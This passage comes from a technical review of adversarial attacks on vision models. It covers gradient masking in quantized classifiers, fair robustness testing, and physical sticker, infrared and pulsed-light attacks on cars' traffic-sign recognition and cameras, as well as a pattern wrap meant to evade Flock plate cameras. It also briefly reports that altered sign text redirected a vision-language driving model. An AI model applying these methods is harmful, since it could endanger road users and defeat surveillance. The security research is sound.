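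The repair had little effect on networks that were actually robust. On a 1-bit ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, accuracy under PGD fell only from 41.3% to 40.7%.

Attacks that don't use gradients can also overestimate robustness. The Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights to 0.4%. But it reduced the accuracy of the version with 1-bit weights and activations only to 21.5%, while PGD with the repaired gradient reduced it to 0.03%.

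Masking isn't inevitable either. Gupta and Ajanthan found none in 1-bit networks for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and ordinary PGD succeeded every time. Those networks kept their first and last layers in floating point and had extra scaling factors between layers. An 8-bit classifier quantized without retraining produces nearly the same scores as the original, so overconfidence shouldn't mask its gradients any more than it masks the original's.

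### Ten attacks at three precisions

Costa and Pinto quantized small benchmark networks to 16 and 8 bits, the precisions that embedded products use, without retraining them. The networks classified CIFAR-10 images, person-detection images from Visual Wake Words, and photographs of diseased coffee plants. Four of the attacks need only a model's outputs, and Costa and Pinto ran these directly on every version. They ran six gradient-based attacks on the full-precision model and then tested the resulting images on the quantized versions.

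The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after some of these attacks. Before any attack, accuracy was 88.3% in full precision, 88.2% at 16 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits.

| Attack | Full precision, direct | 16 bits, direct | 8 bits, direct | 8 bits, images made on the full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, limit per pixel | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
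| Square, limit on total change | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | – | 9.8% |

ZOO estimates gradients from pairs of nearby inputs. On the 8-bit classifier it changed no pixels, so the 87.5% is the accuracy on unmodified images.

The contrast is most striking for the per-pixel Square attack, which left accuracy at 6.1% in full precision and 82.3% at 8 bits. The attack works by testing whether each random change helps, but a small change often leaves an 8-bit network's output unchanged. When Costa and Pinto generated the adversarial images on the full-precision model and tested them on the 8-bit one, accuracy fell to 29.9%. An attacker with no access to the 8-bit classifier would have lowered its accuracy by 52 points more than one who attacked it directly. Costa and Pinto recognised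 this as gradient masking.

The Boundary attack needs only the classifier's final label. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. It cut accuracy below 8% both in full precision and at 8 bits, but the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.01 (about 3/255) in full precision and 0.08 (about 20/255) at 8 bits. The changes at 8 bits would exceed the usual limit of 8/255.

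Costa and Pinto conclude from the Boundary attack's distances that images lie further from the nearest wrong answer after quantization, and that 8-bit classifiers are therefore generally more robust. However, the attack gives only an upper limit on that distance, because it may miss closer wrong answers. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, gives a much tighter limit. The adversarial images it made on the full-precision model reduced the 8-bit classifier's accuracy to 9.8%, although their largest pixel changes averaged less than 0.005. Wrong answers were therefore much closer than the Boundary attack suggested. If any pixel may change by up to 0.01, the 8-bit classifier's real robust accuracy can hardly be much above 10%.

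The attack settings also favoured the quantized classifiers. Costa and Pinto tuned each attack to push the full-precision model's accuracy below random guessing, then reused those settings at 16 and 8 bits. They explain that tuning the attacks for each precision would have taken more engineering effort.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) also concludes that quantization offers some resistance. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under single-step FGSM was 11.9% in full precision, 13.7% at 1 bit, 29.9% at 8 bits and 36.7% at 16 bits. Rounding probably doesn't explain this pattern, because accuracy was much higher at 16 bits, where rounding is very fine, than at 1 bit, where it is coarsest. The more likely cause is the training method, which confines the quantized networks' activations to values between 0 and 1. A stronger attack that searches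 for the smallest successful change left at most 0.1% accuracy at every precision. The average total change it needed was 0.11 in full precision, 0.16 at 8 bits and 0.82 at 1 bit, so any real gain at 8 bits was small.

### The claim of a hardware-specific weakness

Huckelberry and colleagues built their attack images on a full-precision copy of the target, which avoided the step-like function that rounding creates in the quantized model. They conclude that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

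Huckelberry and colleagues' own measurements contradict the idea that the weakness is peculiar to integer hardware. On CIFAR-10, PGD images made on a copy of the model cut accuracy by 47.3 percentage points at 8 bits and by 44.6 points in full precision. Such a weakness should have produced a gap much larger than 2.7 points. They also write that the images transferred equally well to both versions.

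Huckelberry and colleagues base the claim on a ranking of attacks. Their method beat ZOO and both versions of the Square attack against the 8-bit classifier, while the per-pixel Square attack did much better than theirs at full precision. But they took the figures for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who had trained their own networks and used different perturbation sizes. The per-pixel Square attack changed pixel values by about 0.01, a third of the 0.03 allowed in their own attack. The version that limits total change altered some pixel values by 0.22 on average.

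Masking explains the ranking better, because it stalls the rival attacks on an 8-bit network, and almost any attack that avoids it will beat them there. The comparison also omits Costa and Pinto's transfer results, including the AutoAttack images that left the 8-bit classifier with 9.8% accuracy.

The experiment still shows how little access such an attack needs. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that collecting the 50,000 labels for the CIFAR-10 copy would take 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on which of three commercial microcontroller boards runs the target model.

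The attack was much weaker on person detection, where it lowered the 8-bit classifier's accuracy by only 10 to 13 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class problem has a simpler boundary, which is harder to cross. Another possible reason they give is that the copies were at most 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target.

The poor copies are probably the main reason. When Costa and Pinto tested the same type of benchmark network on the same task, AutoAttack images made on the full-precision version cut the 8-bit version's accuracy from 91.0% to 2.2%. A developer who saw only the first experiment could easily conclude that the person detector was robust, when the attack had probably failed because the copy was poor.

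### An 8-bit comparison on equal terms

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, avoided most of these problems, though their data were brain signals rather than images. Their networks use recordings from 22 scalp electrodes to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. The researchers built 8-bit versions with usable gradients and attacked every version with the same budget and the same number of steps and random starts.

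Under PGD, the ShallowConvNet network had an accuracy of 42.4% in full precision and 42.1% at 8 bits, while EEGNet had 22.8% and 22.6%. The EEGNet figures are less informative because both are below the 25% expected from guessing.

Attacks also transferred in both directions between the full-precision and 8-bit versions of EEGNet, which classifies EEG signals rather than images but can be tested the same way. Signals altered to fool the full-precision version reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.8%, almost exactly the result of attacking it directly. The gradients of the two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

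Costa and Pinto found a similarity of 0.99 for their coffee-plant classifiers but 0 for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, even at 16 bits. The zero for CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which PGD images made on the full-precision model had the same effect on the 16-bit version at every budget.

### Rules for a fair robustness test

A fair test assumes that the attacker knows how the classifier works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes this rule from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if its design is public. It also warns that quantizing a network's internal layers makes gradient masking much more likely. The tester therefore has to ask why a standard attack might fail on this network and adapt the attack.

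Defences tested only against attacks that were not adapted to them have a poor record. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks designed for each of thirteen published defences, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) reports that all thirteen failed. Gupta and Ajanthan report that a minor change to the attack's loss function was enough to defeat one defence that combined networks of different precisions.

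Both versions of a classifier must face the same perturbation budget, and the attack must have enough computing time on each. *AttackBench* (2024) finds that researchers often compare attacks using different settings and numbers of model calls, which can unfairly favour one attack. A simple check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy falls further. In a pilot test, Rehman and Shafique got the same average accuracy with 10, 20 and 50 steps, so longer attacks were unlikely to change their comparison.

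This check matters especially on slow chips, where a tester may stop an attack before it finishes and wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that a Square attack on CIFAR-10 would take 9 to 136 hours, depending on the board and the version of the attack.

Testing at a single attack budget can also mislead. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept higher accuracy than full-precision ones at small budgets, but their accuracy fell faster as the attack grew stronger. Plotting accuracy against budget shows both effects. For attacks with no fixed budget, such as the Boundary attack, the size of the successful perturbations is more informative than the success rate.

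Every test of a quantized classifier should include transfer attacks from its full-precision version, which is usually the most similar model available. If these fool more images than a direct attack on the quantized classifier, the direct attack is faulty. The tester should then combine the results by counting an image as fooled if any attack fools it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 100. Each leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces accuracy to 0%.

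The five masking checks do not catch every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat them as conclusive. A single check can also mislead, as it did for the 1-bit ResNet-18, which passed the budget check while its gradients were vanishing.

Finally, the tester should run the altered images on the device itself. Searching for them on a simulated 8-bit model is faster and provides gradients, but the simulation may not match the chip. Rehman and Shafique repeated part of their test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded AI, which ran some operations in 8 bits and others in floating point. Accuracy under attack on the device differed from the simulated accuracy by at most 0.5 points, but the two gave different classifications for about 2% of the attacked inputs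 with EEGNet and 5% with ShallowConvNet.

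## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in real cars

An attacker's printed pattern must pass through the printer, the air, the lens and the car's software before it reaches the sign classifier, and any of these can make the attack fail. Printed signs fooled a production car in 2019, but when researchers tried published attacks on four recent car models, 28 of 30 combinations failed. One possible reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once.

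### What a printed attack has to survive

In a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, a stop sign 75 cm across is about 31 pixels wide at 50 metres and 155 pixels wide at 10 metres. A 5 cm strip of tape on the sign covers two pixels at the longer distance and ten at the shorter one. If the software resizes every cropped sign to 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel averages more than 2 cm of the sign, so finer details of the attacker's pattern disappear even at close range.

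The pattern also changes in the camera image as the car approaches, because the viewing angle grows, shadows and glare alter its colours, and the camera adjusts its exposure. For the car to misread the sign, the detector must still find it, the classifier must give it the wrong label, and the software that combines frames must keep that label. An attacker who wants to hide the sign needs the detector to miss it instead.

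In *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), an ordinary digital attack fooled the classifier on 96.4% of 1,000 images from a German set of traffic-sign photographs. But 89.8% of the successful perturbations stopped working after random changes in perspective, brightness and size.

They made the attack sturdier with a method called expectation over transformation, which optimises one pattern for many distorted copies of the sign at once:

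$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M\cdot\delta)\big) + \max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_p,\, L\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image of the sign, $\delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $M$ confines the pattern to the sign's surface. Each $\tau_i$ is a random distortion, and $F$ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. $c$ sets the weight of a successful attack relative to a faint pattern. The last term penalises a pattern's strength only above $L$, because very faint patterns vanish in printing and filming. Only 3.6% of the patterns made this way stopped working after the random distortions.

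### Early tests with stickers and posters

Sitawarin and colleagues then printed signs 30 inches wide, fixed them to a pole and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. The classifier gave altered traffic signs the attacker's label in 95.7% of the frames in which the detector found them. For altered company logos, which a driver would not take for traffic signs, the figure was 56.6%. However, the car only carried the camera. The classifier was the researchers' own, and they had used its weights to build the attack.

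Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, attacked the traffic-sign recognition system of a production car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They had no access to the system's weights and at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool it.

To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the researchers used their own networks to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs and showed them on a television. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles and ran the photographs through a different network. About 100 signs fooled that network from more than 90% of the positions where it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers chose the final set from these by hand.

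The researchers then drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40% of the signs defeated the sign reader, and those did so on almost every lap. Some made it report the speed limit the researchers had chosen. Others froze it for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. They counted a sign the car ignored as a failed attack.

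The 40% figure comes from a single car and applies to signs that had passed a strict selection. But an attacker can make the same selection with a television and a second network, so the figure is realistic for an attacker willing to do that work.

Stickers still fool newer classifiers, at least at close range. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers used RP2, an earlier sticker attack, to design two paper bars, which they stuck on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of it. Four ordinary classifiers, including two vision transformers, read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 photographs. But the camera was never more than 4.6 metres from the sign, and a moving car has to read it from much further away.

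### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on commercial systems, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

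Wang and colleagues chose the three published sticker attacks that had already worked in the physical world on networks other than the ones used to build them: RP2 (2018), SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing", 2019) and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes", 2022). They used all three to stop the car from reporting a sign at all. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked those teams for advice. On the networks the original attacks had targeted, the rebuilt RP2 scored 60.5% (63.5% in its paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

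Each attack needs a network on which to optimise its pattern. Wang and colleagues used two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to make six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph speed-limit signs. Car 1 could read only stop signs, Car 2 could read both types, and Cars 3 and 4 could read only speed limits. This gave five pairs of car and sign type, each facing six attacks, for a total of 30 combinations.

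The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. The later point applies to speed limits because all three cars that read them display a new limit only once they are level with the sign. Every car displayed every unaltered sign. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded for each attack.

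| Attack | Built on | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two combinations always worked and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on networks other than those used to build the attacks. Those rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work on which cars. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but it prevented Car 2 from detecting the stop sign every time.

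The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is partly due to different ways of measuring success. The earlier papers generally averaged success over individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames scores 50% by the older method but could score 0% by the newer one.

Three runs per combination are also too few for a zero in the table to show that an attack can never work. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gave the result many chances to vary, and that it never did. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed during that time.

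The researchers estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because they counted every vehicle sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands. A manufacturer may use different cameras and software in different models.

Differences in method may explain why Morgulis and colleagues had a much higher success rate than Wang and colleagues. Morgulis and colleagues tried to make the car misread the number on a speed-limit sign rather than miss the sign, and they screened 1,500 candidates before printing any. Wang and colleagues printed 12 signs without such screening. Their result shows that published attacks seldom work on an unfamiliar car, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who can rent the same model and try repeatedly.

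### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for 1 to 3 seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds they drove past the empty spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as though the sign were still there, but Car 1 never did. The three cars kept the stop sign on the display until they had passed the spot, or displayed the speed limit when they reached it.

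In what the researchers call spatial memorization, the car stores a sign's type and location and deletes them only after passing that location, however long this takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, usually retains an object for less than 3 seconds after last detecting it.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one correct detection at any point during the approach is enough for the car. It makes faking a sign easier for the same reason. Suppose a car has ten separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the outcomes are independent. If an attack hides a real sign with 90% probability at each moment, it has to succeed ten times in a row:

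$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If another attack makes a false sign appear with only 10% probability at each moment, it needs to succeed just once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

The attack that nearly always works at each moment succeeds on 35% of approaches, and the one that nearly always fails succeeds on 65%.

In practice, the outcomes at different moments are not independent, since an attack that works at 20 metres will probably still work at 19. If all ten moments had the same outcome, the overall rates would go back to 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. Real rates probably lie between these and the rates for independent moments, so the arithmetic shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

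Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a formula. If $h_j$ is the probability of hiding a sign at moment $j$, and $a_j$ is the probability of faking one, the rates over $m$ moments are

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad \text{faking} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j).$$

When the two probabilities are equal at every moment, faking is always at least as easy as hiding. With five moments and a probability of 50% at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time.

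They then printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs and tested them outdoors, at distances of up to 30 metres, against the public networks used to build the attacks. The table shows how often each attack hid the sign at each distance. The last row is the formula's estimate for a car's whole approach to the sign, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
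|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach (estimate) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign nearly every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores its detections would therefore usually detect the sign before passing it, though perhaps too late to brake comfortably. FTE was least effective between 15 and 20 metres. On six other networks, the three attacks' success rates averaged 39.1% per frame and an estimated 12.6% over a whole approach.

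For false stop signs made with the SIB method, the estimates were 87.6% on the network used to build them and 64.2% on the six other networks. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so their prediction that false signs are the greater danger still needs to be tested on the road.

### Whether memory explains the failures

The results on the cars only partly support this explanation. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without such a memory, while Car 2, which had one, was the only car that any attack fooled. Memory also cannot explain why Car 2 failed to detect the stop sign under two attacks but the speed limit sign under none, since its memory covered both types of sign.

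Memory may well have protected Cars 3 and 4, and Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor. Nobody outside the manufacturers can confirm this, because those cars don't show what they detect from one frame to the next. The stickers may have hidden the sign for most of the approach and failed once, or they may never have worked on these networks.

The formula's estimate of 12.6% is fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars, and the researchers see this as further support. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the estimate is for stop signs at 25 to 35 mph, while the cars drove at 5 mph, mostly past speed-limit signs.

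The scoring may also have helped Car 1. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it. A brief display might have been enough under that rule, so one correct detection could have defeated an attack on any of the four cars, even one that did not keep the sign in memory.

### Road speeds, newer cars and integer arithmetic

The low speed of the tests probably made the attacks harder. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car gets one independent chance per second to store the sign, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Motion blur at higher speeds could damage the attacker's pattern, or it could make the sign harder to read. Morgulis and colleagues got their signs to work at up to 70 km/h, but on a different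 car and with a different aim.

The study covers only attacks that hide signs, although making one sign read as another is the more direct attack on a classifier. If a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work when the car is closest to the sign. Otherwise, it has to work at the first detection, when the sign is only a few dozen pixels wide.

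The tests recorded what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked, although UC Irvine (2025), where the study was done, said the study exposed safety deficiencies in consumer driverless vehicles. For most of the brands they surveyed, including all those tested, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the car combined its camera with map data. A car that does could reject a false sign or supply a missing one, at least where the map is up to date.

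Cars sold since 2024 may behave differently. Researchers have begun to build driving systems on vision-language models, which process images and text together. These models bring a new weakness because they can treat words in the scene as instructions. TechRadar's *Not even road markers are safe from hackers* describes simulations by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University. In one, a car behaved correctly at a stop signal and a crosswalk until a sign with altered text came into view, then tried to turn left while pedestrians were present.

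None of the tests on production cars isolates the effect of quantization. At least some of the cars probably ran integer networks, as Teslas do, but the researchers could not run the same networks in full precision for comparison. Rounding probably does not explain the failed attacks. 8-bit rounding did little to stop digital attacks, and stickers change pixel values far more than those attacks do. The tests are still useful evidence about deployed models because they capture all the effects of conversion and compilation on the network.

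### Attacks with light

A sticker on a traffic sign is visible and affects every passing car until someone removes it, whereas an attacker can use light that people cannot see and switch it on for one particular car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) separates attacks that alter the scene or inject light into the camera from those that tamper with the lens. A scratch or translucent sticker on the lens stays with the car, so inspecting road signs would never reveal it.

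Many light attacks use near-infrared light, which people can't see but camera sensors detect unless a filter blocks it. The University of Florida's *Research on Traffic Sign Recognition Security Wins Two Awards* (2023) reports that researchers could use an infrared laser to make a sign classifier mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) included an outdoor test in which researchers drove a camera past an attacked sign at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away.

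*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim et al., 2026) replaced the laser with cheap infrared LEDs on a spinning fan. The fan turns so fast that the LEDs appear to form a solid shape, such as a disc, in front of the sign, while the fan itself looks nearly transparent to a person. The camera records the full shape only if its exposure lasts at least one rotation, which is a thirtieth of a second for a fan that turns 30 times a second. Exposures in bright daylight are much shorter, so the attack is limited to dim light, mainly at dawn or at night.

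The researchers filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5 to 20 metres. The table shows how often two classifiers misread the sign in indoor tests while a 30 cm LED fan displayed a full disc. Both classifiers read every frame correctly when the fan's LEDs were off.

| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
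| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |

At 5 metres, both classifiers nearly always read the speed limit correctly. A car with spatial memory might therefore correct its mistake at the last moment, if it lets a later reading replace an earlier one. But at night, the same disc fooled the classifiers in 88% to 100% of frames of the speed limit at 5 metres.

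The camera in these tests had no infrared filter, and the attacker has to know that the target car lacks one. Kühr and colleagues propose adding such a filter as a defence. They did not test a complete car, so the results apply only to the camera and classifier.

### Attacks on the camera and on depth

Pulsed light can spoil an image before it reaches a network. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them to keep both bright and dark areas visible. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a flashlight that pulses 120 times a second. A 50-millisecond exposure captures about six pulses, while a 0.8-millisecond one usually captures none. The exposures no longer match, and merging them can produce an image that is far too dark or too bright.

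The researchers tested the pulsed-flashlight attack on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the flashlight 3 metres away. The pulses severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23% of frames. The display also stopped showing the planned or blocked path, which it had shown without the pulses, but the researchers could not observe how the driving software responded.

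In simulations, the effect of this attack dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. A 12-watt source 4 metres from the camera darkened the image by 55% at night but changed it by about 2% in daylight. Images from a camera that takes a single exposure also darkened severely in 27% to 30% of frames, so mismatched exposures are not the only cause of the darkening.

A laser is harder to aim at a car's camera when the car is moving. According to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), an earlier laser attack that made cameras confuse red and green traffic lights required the attacker to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera. In the physical experiments for *TwinIR* (2026), researchers aimed infrared lasers at the cameras of a test vehicle driven at no more than 10 km/h in a closed field. The vehicle's computer only recorded the images, so the experiments don't show how a car would have reacted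 while driving.

Sound can cause motion blur in a camera's images by interfering with its image stabiliser. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates eight camera attacks, four of which are different kinds of this blur.

The clearest recent effect on a vehicle's behaviour came from an attack on depth estimation rather than on sign recognition. Stereo systems estimate distance by matching points between two cameras, and repeating patterns such as stripes can make them match the wrong points. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that half a second of false matches was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. Against one commercial stereo camera, the attack could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer.

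In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Lead researcher Sara Rampazzi says the same error can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects also form repeating patterns.

### Incidents on public roads

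There appears to be no documented case of a malicious attack on a car's sign recognition on a public road. The successful attacks on complete vehicles described above took place on a rooftop, a test track and other controlled sites. The closest thing to everyday use is the work of Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who designs patterns for clothing and car wraps that hinder some surveillance cameras (Tsui, 2026, *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*).

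The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Sign readers make mistakes even without an attack, so a driver whose car misses a speed limit has little reason to suspect the sign. Kühr and colleagues built a 15 cm version of their fan that attaches to a sign with magnets, and an attacker could remove it before anyone inspected the sign.

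## Which sectors are most exposed

There is no known attack on a car's sign recognition on a public road, but some American drivers are already looking for ways to stop roadside cameras from recording their number plates. Both systems are used on public streets, where anyone can change the scene. Drivers have a motive to avoid being recorded, but hardly anyone would benefit from making a stranger's car miss a stop sign.

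### Five questions about exposure

A classifier's robust accuracy does not show whether anyone will attack it or what happens if they succeed. That depends on five questions:

1. Can an outsider alter what the camera sees?
2. Who gains if the classifier makes a mistake?
3. Does a person or a second sensor check the answer?
4. How much harm does one mistake do?
5. Can the manufacturer update the device, and does it?

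The question about harm concerns severity. The other four concern exposure to attack. Without this separation, a sector can look exposed only because its failures would be terrible. A rough formula shows how the two combine:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = n \times p \times u \times h.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts per year, $p$ is the share that produce a wrong answer, $u$ is the share of those that nobody catches, and $h$ is the harm from each uncaught wrong answer. Slow updates keep $p$ high for longer.

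Some invented figures show why the formula needs all four factors. Suppose drivers try to hide from a city's cameras 1,000 times a year. If 10% of attempts succeed, 80% of those go undetected, and each undetected success costs the city $100, the expected harm is $8,000 a year. Now suppose someone attacks a road sign once in ten years, with a 10% chance of fooling a car. If drivers fail to correct 20% of the car's errors and each uncorrected error costs $5 million, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. The totals are similar, but the city would see camera attacks every week and might never see an attack on a sign.

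Which attacks are realistic also depends on what an attacker can access. RAND, an American research organisation, considers it impractical to change every pixel of an image in the physical world, because an attacker is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. Stickers and other physical attacks are therefore the main concern where outsiders can reach only the scene.

An attacker will also compare a perturbation with cruder methods. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this point with the example of an attacker who knocks over a stop sign so that cars miss it.

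### Security and number-plate cameras

Flock Safety's roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles for American police departments and other customers. The camera runs Android on a Qualcomm smartphone processor (Qualcomm, 2020). In 2026, hackers took down one of these cameras and copied its storage. Cox (2026) reports in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that software on the device detects vehicles, people, bicycles and number plates. According to Flock Safety, the camera then sends images to the company's servers, where software identifies the characters on the plate.

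Only the detector on the camera has to fit on a small chip, because the software that reads the plates runs on servers. Integer arithmetic would suit a solar-powered device, but there appears to be no public confirmation that Flock uses it, and a phone's graphics processor can also run floating-point networks.

People want to defeat these cameras. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man in Minnesota who blocks one with a sign taped to a roof rake. This is far easier than designing an adversarial pattern, but it blocks only one camera, and only while he stands there. A pattern on a car would be in view of every camera the car passes.

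Some errors are also easier to catch than others. If the system matches a plate to the wrong car, a police officer can read the plate before acting, but a car that the camera never registers leaves no record to check.

Flock can update its cameras remotely, but that has not kept all of their software current. *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (Lee, 2026) describes a camera with a June 2025 software build running on Android 8.1, with security patches from June 2018. This is only one camera, and a company can replace a detector without replacing the operating system. Even so, a device with an update mechanism can carry known weaknesses for years.

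### The car-wrap test of August 2026

Bill Swearingen, the security researcher behind the noRecognition project, worked with Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, to test a patterned wrap on a 2009 Toyota Yaris. He had the car driven past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas, and told TechCrunch afterwards that they had proved the wrap was effective.

Swearingen's software generates a pattern, tests it against detection programs and adjusts it whenever they still recognise the object underneath. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that, by his count, this took about 31 million tests and succeeded against all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. The wrap leaves the camera's view intact but is meant to stop the detection software from registering a car in the picture. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped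 A Toyota* called the result encouraging but noted that it was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

A fuller account in September was less flattering. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes how the camera responded as Donut Media covered more of the Yaris:

| Condition of the car | Camera's response |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected the car with over 90% confidence |
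| Body wrapped | Still detected it, at times with no visible effect from the pattern |
| Body and windows wrapped | Did not trigger |

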